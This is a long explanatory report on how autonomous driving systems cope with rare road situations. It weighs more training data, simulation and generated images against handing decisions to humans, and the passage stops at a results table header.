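# Rare Road Situations in Autonomous Driving: More Training Data or Handover to a Human

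## The problem of rare road situations and the two responses

An automated driving system uses sensors, computers and software to steer, accelerate and brake a vehicle in traffic. Such systems now cope well with ordinary traffic. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global safety rules for fully automated driving, a decade after early forecasts of widespread automation had failed to come true, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Many of the systems' remaining failures happen in situations they have rarely or never encountered. Developers can add more of these situations to the training data so that the system learns to drive through them unaided, or they can have the system measure its own uncertainty and hand the decision to a human when that uncertainty is high.

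A temporary lane closure shows what each response involves. Suppose a utility crew has dug a trench in the right-hand side of a two-way city street. Cones lead traffic across the painted centre line into the oncoming lane, and a worker at the far end holds a sign that reads STOP on one side and SLOW on the other. The lane markings still lead straight into the trench. Most human drivers follow the cones, ignore the markings and wait for the worker to turn the sign to SLOW.

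Software finds this hard for reasons that Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024), in *ROADWork Dataset*, set out. No two work zones are alike. Cones and barriers do not follow the layout of lanes and pavements, and crews often suspend the normal traffic rules and put temporary ones in their place. In one video sequence a worker turns the sign from STOP to SLOW as a truck goes by, so a system that has correctly labelled "worker" and "sign" still lacks the one fact it needs. (People struggle here too: 954 died in American work zones in 2021.)

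### From sensor data to a path

Many driving systems work as a chain of modules. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists these as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns camera images and laser or radar returns into a description of the scene, including objects such as cones and lane lines. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands.

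The newer end-to-end design replaces the chain with a single model that maps sensor input directly to driving commands. In a modular system, engineers can trace an error to the module that made it, but errors also pass down the chain and accumulate. An end-to-end model avoids this accumulation but is much harder to inspect, as Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) explain in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. A common way to train such a model is behaviour cloning. Developers record human driving, run the model on the recorded sensor data, compare its output with what the driver did, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the difference.

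This procedure constrains the model where there are examples and much less reliably elsewhere. Given a scene unlike any in the recordings, the model still computes a path with the same parameters, but nothing guarantees that the path is good. The error at the closure might arise because people in ordinary recordings drive between the painted lines nearly all the time. A model can therefore fit those recordings very well by relying on the paint, which would lead it into the cones at the closure.

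Engineers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike the training data. Phil Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives the example of a system trained on data from dry days and wet days. A damp road is between the two groups of examples, and the model may arbitrarily treat it as either one. A frozen road is outside both, so the model has no basis for any response. Koopman thinks a third case is trickier because it involves only pedestrians, poles and stop signs, which any good training set includes. If a pedestrian rests a hand on a stop sign's pole that is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and then go. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign.

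### The long tail and coverage

The long tail is the many kinds of road situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter for safety. Coverage is the share of situations met on the road, weighted by how often they occur, that the training data represent well enough for correct driving. If a hypothetical fleet meets 100,000 situations a day and its training data represent all but 100 of them well enough, its coverage is 99.9%. Russell Ong, who leads product management at the data-labelling firm iMerit, told Tech Brew (2026) that many executives would be comfortable if the required figure were 99.9%, but that carmakers have learned it is closer to 99.997%. If that figure is read as coverage, the hypothetical fleet would still meet three situations a day that its training data don't represent well enough.

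Situations that are common on the road can still be under-represented in the training data. School buses are common, yet Waymo's robotaxis have had trouble driving around them. Tech Brew considers these failures too common to be "edge cases", the industry's term for odd and infrequent events. Koopman prefers to call anything under-represented in the training data an edge case, however familiar it is to people. His usage fits the engineering problem better, but he also holds that any mistake the vehicle makes without an equipment fault is by definition an edge case. Under that rule, no failure could count as evidence against the training method itself, only as evidence of missing data.

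Developers can also reduce the problem by limiting where and when a system drives. The conditions they design it for are called its operational design domain. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of state rules, lists geography, road type, speed, weather and time of day among them. A company with no data on snow can keep its cars parked when it snows. But a car can still encounter the lane closure while every listed condition holds, since the crew's trench is on a mapped street, the weather is fine and the speed is low.

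### The closure with more training data

Public driving datasets contain few work zones. Ghosh and colleagues note that the widely used nuScenes dataset has only 19 driving sequences with work zones, and they found work zones in 0.4% and 2.3% of the images in two other large collections. They therefore assembled 7,416 images from 18 American cities and labelled the cones, barriers, signs and workers in them. They tested detectors on these images using average precision, which measures how completely and accurately a detector finds objects on a scale from 0 to 100. Two general-purpose detectors built to recognise objects from a written description scored 2.9 and 4.2. A standard detector they trained on the new images scored about 30.

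That is a large gain from a modest amount of data, and it illustrates the coverage response on a small scale, but it has limits. Work-zone equipment differs from city to city, and a detector that had labelled images from only one city did worse in the others. Even with a technique meant to help it adapt, it stayed 13.8 points behind a detector trained on all the cities in finding barricades, and 20.7 points behind in finding vertical panels, on a more lenient version of the same scale. Nearly all the images show daytime scenes in decent weather, so closures on wet nights remain about as poorly represented as before. The study also did not use its models to drive a car. The researchers did train a model to predict, from an image, the path that the recording vehicle went on to take. Its estimate of where that path led was within half a degree of the true direction in 53.6% of cases, which does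 not show that it could steer a car past a trench.

### The closure with a handover

The car can also be given a measure of its own uncertainty. As it nears the cones, the planner might rate two paths almost equally, one between the painted lines and one along the cones. If the measure crosses a threshold the developers set, the car slows down and sends a request to a human. Who receives the request depends on the vehicle.

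SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) calls Levels 2, 3 and 4 partial, conditional and high driving automation. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises constantly. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request, an alert to resume driving. At Level 4 no human has to respond, because the system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop itself. The line between Levels 3 and 4 had caused confusion, so a 2021 revision tried to clarify it and also added terms for remote support (SAE International, *SAE revises levels of driving automation*, 2021).

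A handover is any transfer of control or of a decision from the driving system to a human. In a Level 3 car, the person in the driver's seat takes control, and has to look up, understand the cones and take the wheel within the time budget. This is the interval between the request and the moment when the system can no longer handle the situation. Atakishiyev and colleagues list approaching construction zones among the typical triggers and say the whole handover usually takes a few seconds.

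A driverless car sends its request to a remote human instead. In remote assistance, the human answers a question or suggests a path, for instance by confirming that the lane beyond the cones is open, while the car keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the human steers, accelerates and brakes directly. The California draft defines the two roles separately. Waymo says it uses only remote assistance and that its robotaxis are never remotely driven in commercial operation. Its safety chief described this policy in a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, as Auto Connected Car News' *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2026) reports.

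Constant supervision differs from a handover, although both use a human as backup. A Level 2 driver cannot count on a request to take over at the closure, so she has to notice for herself that the car is heading for the trench. The same is true of a test driver in a company's prototype, even one meant for Level 4. A handover frees the human from watching but relies on the system to detect the problem, which is both its appeal and its main risk.

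If nobody answers, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre by stopping or pulling over. The California draft describes the end state as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Stopping is usually safer than guessing, but a robotaxi that halts at the first cone blocks the only open lane. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* recounts how hundreds of Waymo vehicles stalled during a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025 and obstructed traffic across the city.

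### What each response has to show

Coverage succeeds only if the situations still missing from the data are rare enough or mild enough. The risk from each missing situation depends on how often it occurs, how likely the system is to act wrongly in it, and how much harm follows. The coverage percentage measures only the first of these. Many gaps in which the system sometimes clips a cone at walking pace may be tolerable, but even one in which it fails to yield to a worker on foot may be too many. Koopman therefore insists that risk matters more than frequency. The added data must also change the system's behaviour. Koopman points to a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, and he suspects that bad behaviour is hard to train out of end-to-end models.

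Handover works only if the system detects the problem in time, a human is available, and that human decides correctly. Suppose each step succeeds in 95% of the closures that the system cannot handle, given that the earlier steps succeeded. All three then succeed in about 86% of those closures, so handover fails in roughly one in seven. These figures are invented, but the success rates of the steps in a real handover multiply in the same way.

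How much the failure matters depends on where it occurs. If no human is available, the car can still stop, but if the system never detects the problem, it neither requests help nor stops. In this silent failure, the car acts wrongly without any rise in measured uncertainty. At the closure, it would keep driving between the painted lines. A wrong answer from the human is nearly as bad, because the car may have no way to detect the error. On 12 January 2026, a robotaxi in Austin passed a stopped school bus that had its red lights on and its stop signs extended. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) traces the incident to a remote assistant who had received the car's query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Three human drivers had also passed the bus.

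Time limits what both kinds of human can do. Koopman estimates that a remote assistant may need tens of seconds or more to understand a complicated scene, and may have to review what happened before the request, such as the car passing a "road closed" sign a few hundred metres back. That delay is acceptable for a car waiting at a row of cones but not for one at motorway speed, which is one reason remote assistance works better in slow city traffic than for a lorry on a fast road.

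### Who favours which

Developers of data-driven systems argue for training on more rare situations. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) argues that driving systems must learn to detect, understand and respond to rare cases to scale safely, and presents the company's tools for finding such failures and turning them into targeted training. One strength of this approach is that an improvement that works can be sent to every car in the fleet, and the cars can then apply it immediately, without waiting for a person. Developers can also simulate rare events instead of waiting for them to happen. Waymo says its simulator can produce scenes from tornadoes to wandering elephants, according to Axios' *Future of Mobility*, which adds that not all experts are convinced.

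The better version of this case relies on reasoning rather than exhaustive data collection. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that trying to gather every edge case is like a game of Pokémon and fails because new situations keep appearing. He said a 16-year-old fresh from driver's education copes with unfamiliar scenes by reasoning about them, and a system that models how people and the world behave would need far less data than one that memorises. Yu and colleagues also regard weak reasoning as the main bottleneck and hope that large language models can supply it, but they note that these models are slow, while vehicle control works in milliseconds. If this approach works, a few thousand closures in the training data might prepare a car for every kind of closure. However, Olson has a commercial interest in this view, and the 20-point drop between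 one American city and another suggests that, at least in recognition, learning did not transfer that far.

Safety researchers such as Koopman expect that humans will still have a role. He argues that the supply of edge cases is practically infinite and the world keeps changing, so training will probably not solve the problem in the foreseeable future. People also face unfamiliar situations, but they get by using common sense and a feeling that something is wrong. He adds that the companies have conceded the point in practice, since their robotaxis already call on remote assistants. Executives describe the assistants' work as optional advice, but he considers it essential to safety. Koopman still supports training, and wants engineers to fix an edge case the first time they see it, with a human to cover the cases they have not yet seen.

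He acknowledges a weakness in his position. Learned systems tend to be over-confident in situations they lack training for, and getting a robotaxi to request help at the right time is, in his words, "far from a solved problem". If the training data doesn't include the lane closure, the car may misjudge both the path and its own certainty.

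## How rare situations limit learning from data

### The chance of meeting something new

Engineers can use a fleet's driving log to estimate how often the fleet will meet a new kind of situation. They count the kinds that have occurred exactly once and divide by the total number of observations. The statistician I. J. Good published this rule, now called the Good-Turing estimate, in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a fleet has driven 10 million miles, each mile counts as one observation, and 1,000 kinds of situation have occurred exactly once. Dividing 1,000 by 10 million gives one in 10,000, so the fleet will meet a new kind about every 10,000 miles on average. If its cars drive a combined 100,000 miles a day, they will meet about ten new kinds a day.

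If one mile is removed from the log at random, the chance that it held a kind of situation found nowhere else in the log is the number of kinds that appear only once divided by the number of miles. The next mile the fleet drives has almost the same chance of holding a new kind, because it is in almost the same position as the removed mile. This estimate doesn't require knowing how many kinds of situation exist, which nobody knows for roads.

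The estimate assumes that future driving will resemble past driving. When a fleet opens in a second city, the old log understates how much will be new there. The estimate also depends on how finely engineers sort situations, since a log that separates a trench behind cones from a trench behind barriers will contain more situations that appear only once. Finally, the estimate does not account for harm. Koopman compares a severe crash to a lottery win in reverse. Someone studying a lottery from a sample of a million tickets would probably find no grand prize, even though that is the prize people dream of winning.

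### How slowly the unseen share falls

The unseen share is the share of driving made up of kinds of situation absent from the log. The shape of the long tail determines how quickly this share falls with more driving. A common model ranks the kinds from most to least frequent and assumes that the frequency of the kind at rank i is proportional to i^(−b), for some b greater than 1. The tenth kind is 100 times rarer than the most common one at b = 2 but only about 18 times rarer at b = 1.25, so with the smaller b, far more of the driving belongs to kinds a long way down the list.

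After n observations, a kind with frequency p has occurred about n × p times. Kinds with p well above 1/n have almost certainly occurred, and kinds with p well below it almost certainly have not. The boundary is near the rank k where k^(−b) equals 1/n, so k is about n^(1/b). The frequencies of all kinds beyond rank k have a sum proportional to k^(−(b−1)). Substituting n^(1/b) for k shows that the unseen share falls as n^(−(b−1)/b).

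At b = 2, the unseen share is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes 4 times as many miles. At b = 1.25, it is inversely proportional to the fifth root, and halving it takes 32 times as many. The difference grows quickly for larger improvements. Russell Ong gives two figures for the performance carmakers need, 99.9% and 99.997%, which leave shortfalls of 0.1% and 0.003%. If those shortfalls are unseen shares, reducing the first to the second takes about 1,100 times as much data at b = 2 and about 41 million times as much at b = 1.25.

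It is hard to say which value of b suits roads. A fleet operator could estimate b from how the fleet's Good-Turing estimate falls as miles accumulate. But the result would depend on how engineers define a kind of situation, and it would be least reliable for the rarest situations, where it matters most.

### From seeing a situation to learning it

A model seldom learns much from seeing a rare situation once. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that as situations become rarer, the data needed to learn them grows much faster than the data needed to encounter them. Mobileye, the driving-technology company that Shashua co-founded, published the essay on its website in May 2026.

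In an artificial problem small enough to analyse on paper, a neural network has to give each input one of two labels. Nine inputs in ten belong to one common type, whose label is random, with equal odds, because both answers are correct. This type represents the many moments in traffic when a driver could reasonably merge or wait, but the recording shows only the choice the driver made. The remaining tenth consists of many rare kinds, each with one correct label, and the frequency of the i-th kind is proportional to i^(−b). The network learns by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each example to improve the network's answer to it.

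A rare kind of situation with frequency p appears about p × T times over T training steps. Each appearance pushes the relevant part of the network in the same direction, so the pushes add up to a signal of size p × T.

The common examples also push, but because their labels are coin tosses, their pushes cancel on average. The sum of these pushes still drifts like a random walk, typically moving a distance proportional to √T after T steps. This drift spreads over the d dimensions of the input, so it disturbs the one direction the rare kind depends on by about √(T/d).

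The network learns the rare kind only if the signal, p × T, is at least about as large as this noise, √(T/d). Their ratio is p × √(T × d), so T must be at least of the order of 1/(d × p²).

This result is much worse than the earlier calculation because of the square. A kind that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to appear but a hundred times as long to learn. If d = 1,000 and we ignore constant factors, a kind that makes up one example in a million first appears after about a million examples, but the network needs a billion examples to learn it, including 1,000 of that kind. For a kind that makes up one example in ten million, the network needs 100 billion examples, including 10,000 of that kind.

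The remaining error is roughly the combined frequency of all the kinds of situations the network has not yet learned. The earlier calculation still applies, but the boundary between learned and unlearned kinds is now at a frequency of about 1/√(d × T). The error therefore falls as T^(−(b−1)/(2b)), which has half the exponent for the unseen share. Halving the error requires 16 times as much data at b = 2 and 1,024 times as much at b = 1.25.

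### How far to trust the derivation

The algebra is correct for the problem as constructed, but real driving models differ from it in several ways. The derivation assumes a network with one hidden layer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would do even worse, but they don't prove it. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, and they say larger batches behave similarly. Developers often use other methods. For example, in the Waymo study *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained their models with AdamW, which rescales the adjustment to each parameter separately and isn't covered by the derivation.

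The noise that makes it hard to learn from rare situations comes entirely from ambiguity in the common examples. Some ordinary driving is ambiguous, but on an empty straight road nearly every driver does the same thing. If most common situations are clear-cut, they add less noise, and a model can learn from the rare ones sooner.

In a companion essay, *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) also suggest that the theory matches observation, noting that b = 1.25 gives an exponent of exactly 0.1, close to what they say researchers find in practice. But they did not measure b. The formula yields any exponent between 0 and 0.5 depending on b, so matching 0.1 with a chosen value is weak evidence. The essay then presents Meteor, Mobileye's in-house tool for finding and fixing classes of failure, as a way around the problem. Mobileye thus has a commercial interest in the conclusion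 that collecting more ordinary data is too slow.

Both essays also wrongly attribute an exponent below 0.1 to the Chinchilla law, which describes how language models improve with scale. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022), which derived that law, reports an exponent of about 0.28 for data. The lower number matches an older study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), which found about 0.095.

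The two language studies used different formulas, which explains part of the gap. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve that falls towards zero. Hoffmann and colleagues added a floor, a part of the loss that no amount of data removes, and their 0.28 describes how quickly the rest shrinks. A curve that levels off towards a floor looks shallower when fitted without one.

The amount of data needed depends heavily on the choice of exponent. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate that at an exponent of 0.1, cutting error a hundredfold takes 10^20 times the data. At 0.28, a hundredfold cut in the part of the error above the floor takes about 14 million times the data, and halving that part takes about 12 times instead of 1,024. The warning about diminishing returns still holds, because 14 million times the data is impractical for anyone who already has a large fleet, but the claim that the increase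 must be twenty orders of magnitude does not. Both exponents describe how well a model predicts text, so they are weak evidence of how often a car makes mistakes.

### Measured scaling in driving

Researchers test driving models in two ways. In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded sensor data and outputs a path, and the researchers measure how far this path is from the one the human driver took. The path does not affect the data the model receives next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator, and each action changes the scene it must respond to next.

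Company teams have produced the largest of these studies. Besides the Waymo work, they include *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), with authors from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, June 2026), a smaller academic study, also examines what the models represent internally.

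| Study | Training data | Open-loop result | Closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations (about 30,000 hours) | Average distance from the human path falls with an exponent of −0.188, fitted without a floor | Weighted score for safety, comfort, rules, efficiency and navigation in 100 scenes; no power law |
| Naumann and colleagues | 16 to 8,192 hours | Distance from the human position after 3 seconds falls towards a floor with an exponent of about −0.4 | Distance driven before leaving the road in two motorway scenarios; flat after 256 hours |
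| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours in the full dataset | Training loss and distance from the human path fall with computing power; a floor improves the fit | Number of failed scenarios falls with computing power along a similar curve |
| Jeon and colleagues | 100 to 80,000 scenes of 9 seconds (up to about 200 hours) | Prediction loss falls roughly as a power law | Collisions and road departures fall, then level off at about 10,000 to 20,000 scenes |

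All the open-loop curves show diminishing returns. With Zheng's exponent, halving the error takes about 40 times the data. Naumann and colleagues doubled their data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours and reduced the error after three seconds from 0.936 to 0.912 metres. They estimated that a further 5% improvement would take about 273,000 more hours, or roughly 33 times what they had. The error floor in their fitted curve implies that even unlimited data would reduce the error by only 6% or 7%. These extrapolations may be too optimistic, because a curve fitted to the smaller datasets predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough for an accuracy that actually took 8,192.

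Much of that floor came from the small network they used, though. When they replaced its image-processing part with one about twice the size, the model reached the same accuracy with roughly 3,000 hours. A developer whose progress stalls as data accumulates may need a larger model before more data, and an exponent measured on a single network does not describe driving in general.

### Why closed-loop gains stop early

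In the NVIDIA study's closed-loop tests, the distance the model drove before leaving the road stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at about one kilometre, while the open-loop error kept falling for another five doublings of the data. One reason is that the model's small errors carry the car to positions that no human driver recorded, such as half a metre off centre and pointing at the kerb, where the model has little training data to guide it. A driving model can therefore create rare situations itself, even on an ordinary road.

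Zheng and colleagues saw a milder version of this. Their scores for navigation and efficiency kept rising with more data, but those for safety and comfort rose quickly and then slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. They concluded that the kinds of situations in the data matter more than the amount of data. Without enlarging the dataset, they increased the examples of one badly handled kind of situation from 4,972 to 21,836, which cut the error on it by about a third. Increasing the examples of another kind from 643 to 2,569 cut the error by about 23%.

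In the study by Jeon and colleagues, the share of unseen test cases in which the imitation model hit another vehicle fell from 18.3% with 100 training scenes to 7.3% with 10,000, and was still 7.3% with 80,000. They also trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises in a simulator and receives rewards for good driving. That model collided in only 2.3% of cases after training on 10,000 scenes. The scenes evidently contained useful information that the imitation model failed to learn.

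The Waymo study is the strongest counterevidence. Baniodeh and colleagues counted a scenario as failed if the model caused a collision or made far more or less progress than the human driver. Failures kept falling as they used more computing power for training. Their dataset was also by far the largest of the four.

The researchers' closed-loop curve does not show what more data would do for a model of fixed size, because they enlarged the models together with the data. They found it best to grow the model about one and a half times as fast as the data. They also warn that their range of computing power is too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance. Failures may have kept falling because the models grew. However, model size can't be the whole explanation for the plateaus elsewhere, because Naumann and colleagues tried larger models in closed loop and the plateau stayed where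 it was.

The inputs also differed. Waymo's models received the position, speed and size of each road user, the lanes and the state of the traffic lights. NVIDIA's had to interpret camera images, and simulated images look different from real ones. Because Waymo's models didn't process images, the Waymo curve leaves out a part of the long tail that depends on recognition, such as reading a sign held by a road worker.

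### What average error leaves out

None of these curves directly measures performance in rare situations, because they average over driving that is mostly lane keeping. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of NVIDIA's data, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%. With 8,192 hours of data, the error after three seconds was 0.88 metres for lane keeping, 1.54 metres for lane changes and 1.73 metres for turns. Turns would be harder to predict even if they were common, but their larger errors barely affect the overall average.

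In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well a planned path's distance from a human driver's path reflects its danger. They took 151 difficult scenes from a Waymo dataset and compared the paths proposed by several planners with the path an expert driver took. Human annotators, helped by language models, judged whether each proposed path added a threat absent from the expert's path. They found an added threat in 65% of scenes for the planner Poutine and 51% for RAP, even though Poutine's paths were closer to the expert's on average (2.44 metres away, against 2.62 for RAP).

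Annotators flagged threats of collision in 17% of scenes for Poutine and 9% for RAP. These percentages are high partly because the annotators were told to flag any plausible threat, including poor driving that would not lead to a crash. The ranking is more useful than the percentages. Average distance treats a metre of error towards an oncoming car the same as a metre towards an empty lane, although the first is far worse.

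The measured exponents therefore can't show whether Mobileye's theory is right. Even if average path error tracked the combined frequency of unlearned kinds of situation, Zheng's exponent of −0.188 would fit Mobileye's formula at b = 1.6 and the simpler unseen-share formula at b = 1.23 equally well. Telling the two apart would require an independent measurement of b and a curve for errors on rare situations alone.

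### Whether an unseen kind has to be a failure

The calculations so far assume that a model must learn each kind of situation separately. Defenders of data-driven training reply that models generalise, so a car may cope with a kind of situation it has never met. The rate of failures caused by novelty is the rate at which cars meet new kinds of situation multiplied by the chance of failing in one. If a fleet meets a new kind every 10,000 miles and copes with 99 out of 100, novelty causes only one failure per million miles on average.

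In Mobileye's construction, the correct label of each rare kind can be set independently of all the others, so learning about one kind doesn't help the network with another. If the same lesson, to follow the cones, applied to 100 equally rare kinds of lane closure, it would occur 100 times as often as any single kind. Because the data requirement is inversely proportional to the square of the frequency, it would fall by a factor of 10,000. The difficulty of learning the long tail therefore depends on the number of separate lessons it contains, which may be far smaller than the number of kinds.

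To test how a model handles situations missing from its training data, Zheng and colleagues left out two of their 23 scenario types: steering around an obstacle at motorway speed and waiting in a queue to turn. A model trained on 50,000 demonstrations of the other types did clearly worse on these two than on similar scenes it had trained on. With 2 million demonstrations, the gap narrowed sharply, and the error for the motorway obstacle fell below that for the comparison scenes. The researchers attribute the motorway result to the model's ability to combine fast driving and low-speed avoidance, which it had learned from separate examples.

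This is evidence for the reply, but it comes from favourable conditions. The test was open loop and covered only two types, both of which blend skills that were plentiful in the training data. Some new combinations are not blends of familiar skills. A model that blends its responses to familiar parts could easily misjudge Koopman's stop sign, whose pole may be fixed in the ground or held by a worker. His examples also include local habits and events, such as the school drop-off queue on the first day of term, where good driving depends on knowledge that may not be visible in the scene.

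Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of other road users that Waymo's cars had observed, then had the models predict the path of the Waymo car itself. Ten observed miles were as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers. This could make data on unusual behaviour cheaper to collect, since models can learn from passing cars too. But the observations all came from Waymo's cars on the same roads, and evidence of transfer between drivers doesn't show whether a model can cope with an unfamiliar kind of situation.

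Jeon and colleagues looked inside their models for signs of a general skill, anticipating what other vehicles will do. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict a nearby vehicle's future position from the model's internal activity. In the cases that ended in a collision, the imitation model's activity clearly indicated the space close around the car only in the last second before impact, too late to avoid a crash.

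Selection partly explains that finding, because the cases would not include collisions that the model predicted in time to avoid. The probe was also crude, since it divided the surroundings into squares 12.5 metres wide. Another experiment avoids the selection problem. The researchers removed all other vehicles from the test scenes, which should make driving easier, but the models left the road more often. The models had apparently learned to use traffic as a cue for where to drive. More training data reduced this dependence but did not eliminate it.

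With more data, the imitation model also learned to disregard distant vehicles, a general behavior that can be learned from any crowded road. Even after 80,000 scenes, its internal activity did not clearly distinguish nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away.

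## Finding, simulating and generating rare situations for training

If ordinary driving adds rare situations slowly, developers can collect or create them deliberately. Zheng and colleagues achieved gains by rebalancing a fixed dataset, which suggests that this can work, but getting the examples is the hard part. Developers can search recorded drives, build situations in a simulator, or generate camera images with a learned model. They can also train a model to reason, hoping it will cope without examples.

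### Searching recorded drives

A fleet's archive may already hold many lane closures that nobody has labelled. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of Motional, an American self-driving company. They cut the logs into 30-second clips and ran a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, on the front-camera footage. The model gave each clip a difficulty score from 1 to 10 and assigned it to a predefined type, such as work zones. Clips that scored 5 or more went to human experts, who confirmed 82% as long-tail situations and discarded the rest. The experts then marked the moment when the car had to make a decision, and the researchers kept the ten seconds on either side. This produced 20,000 clips from four cities, totalling about 105 hours.

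The 82% is the share of the model's selections that were right. It doesn't measure how many rare events the model missed, because the experts never saw the clips it wrongly scored as routine. Estimating that number would require people to check a random sample of low-scoring clips.

The selection rule has a blind spot too. An unusual object or event counted only if it changed how the car drove, for example by making it brake or yield. This sensibly keeps out clips in which something odd stands harmlessly by the roadside. But if a car drove past a worker's STOP sign without slowing, the rule could discard the clip, although a developer would badly want to see it. (Fleets can also flag drives in which a human took over or the system's uncertainty rose.)

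A search can find only what the archive contains, and even collections made for rare events have large gaps. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared NVIDIA's and Waymo's collections at complex intersections. NVIDIA's had 671 examples in which cones, closures or temporary routing overrode the lane markings, and Waymo's had 52. NVIDIA's also had 62 examples of a worker or police officer directing traffic, while Waymo's had none. A model trained only on Waymo's collection would therefore learn nothing about the worker at the lane closure.

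### Building hard cases in a simulator

In a simulator, engineers specify the road, the weather and what other road users do, and software renders what the car's cameras would see. They also need a driver to demonstrate the right response. *RoboTron-Sim* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) ran its simulations in CARLA, a widely used urban driving simulator, with a driving agent trained by reinforcement learning as the demonstrator. The agent received the exact position and intention of every road user directly from the simulator, so it did not have to recognise anything in an image. *RoboTron-Sim* mixed the resulting 47,553 samples with 28,130 real ones from nuScenes.

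The simulated drives were much harder than the real ones. Night driving made up 12% of the real samples and 41% of the simulated ones, rain 20% and 52%, and turns 11% and 54%. The simulated set also included 13 types of dangerous event, such as jaywalking pedestrians and vehicles cutting in.

The researchers then tested the model on real recordings. Adding the simulated cases to training reduced the average distance between the model's path and the human driver's from 1.29 to 0.67 metres at night, in rain and in turns. The share of its paths that hit something fell from 1.77% to 0.96%. Little changed in easy conditions. Simulated data with the same mix of conditions as nuScenes reduced the distance in hard conditions only to 1.07 metres and barely changed the collision rate. This suggests that the emphasis on hard cases mattered more than the extra volume of data.

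When this method fails, it is typically because the model does not apply what it learned from rendered images to real ones. With the same simulated data, the error of VAD, an established end-to-end model, fell only from 0.88 to 0.87 metres in hard conditions. To get their larger gain, Xiao and colleagues added a text prompt indicating whether a scene was simulated or real, and a component that supplied each camera's position and geometry. Together, these additions reduced the average error over all conditions from 0.91 to 0.56 metres.

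When trained on real data alone, the model had a larger error in hard conditions than VAD, though the two may not have received the same information about the car's own motion. Its improvement over VAD is therefore smaller than the near-halving of its error suggests.

Simulation worked best as a supplement to real data. Training on a quarter of the real data plus all the simulated data gave an error of 0.67 metres across all conditions, slightly better than the 0.72 metres from training on all the real data without simulation. Training on simulated data alone gave 1.24 metres.

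Night, rain and turns are under-represented in nuScenes, but they are not rare on the road. Xiao and colleagues illustrate the 13 dangerous event types but don't score them separately, so their results don't show whether simulated jaywalkers made the model safer around real ones. The tests were also open loop, and Sun and colleagues found that how closely a planned path matches a human's is a poor indicator of danger.

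### Generating camera images with a learned model

A world model is a neural network that learns from recorded video how scenes look and change. It generates new video from a starting image, a road layout or a written description. Engineers don't have to model each object by hand, and the images can look more like real footage than a conventional simulator's. Its usual errors are inconsistencies, such as an object that disappears between frames or doesn't match across overlapping camera views.

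Liu and colleagues use this technology only to generate missing camera views. Many rare events exist only as dashcam video from a single front camera, while driving models typically need several views. Their system, OpenLongTail, keeps the recorded front view. To generate the others, it first uses the video to estimate the car's path and the distance to each point in the image. It then projects the front-camera pixels to where a side camera would have seen them. For the rear cameras, it uses earlier front-camera frames, which show what the car has since passed. A video model fills in everything else one camera at a time, using the views already generated so that neighbouring images match.

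This method produced fairly consistent scenes. In places the model had not trained on, 82% of the points matched between generated views fitted the geometry of the cameras, against 19% for the best rival method. But the images were still far from what the real cameras had recorded. Even in the most accurate view, the typical pixel error was about a fifth of the full brightness range. Such errors are unsurprising, since the front camera never saw much of the area, but they could matter for training. If a cyclist was riding beside the car, the generated side view may leave her out, and a driving model trained on that view would then learn from a driver making room for someone missing from the image.

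### Closed-loop results for real and generated data

To test whether the generated views helped, Liu and colleagues further trained Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA driving model that combines vision, language and driving actions. The model takes four camera views. OpenLongTail generated the left and right views, and the other two were the recorded front view and an enlarged crop of it. Each version of the model then drove in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes in 3D and renders new images as the car moves.

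The baseline is Alpamayo R1 without extra training. Every other version was trained further on 10,000 randomly chosen drives, and some were also trained on rare events from NVIDIA's collection or from both NVIDIA's and Waymo's. Each cell gives the AlpaSim score (higher is better), followed by the collision rate.

| Extra training data | Complex intersections | Cyclists | Uncommon vehicles | Work zones | Average |
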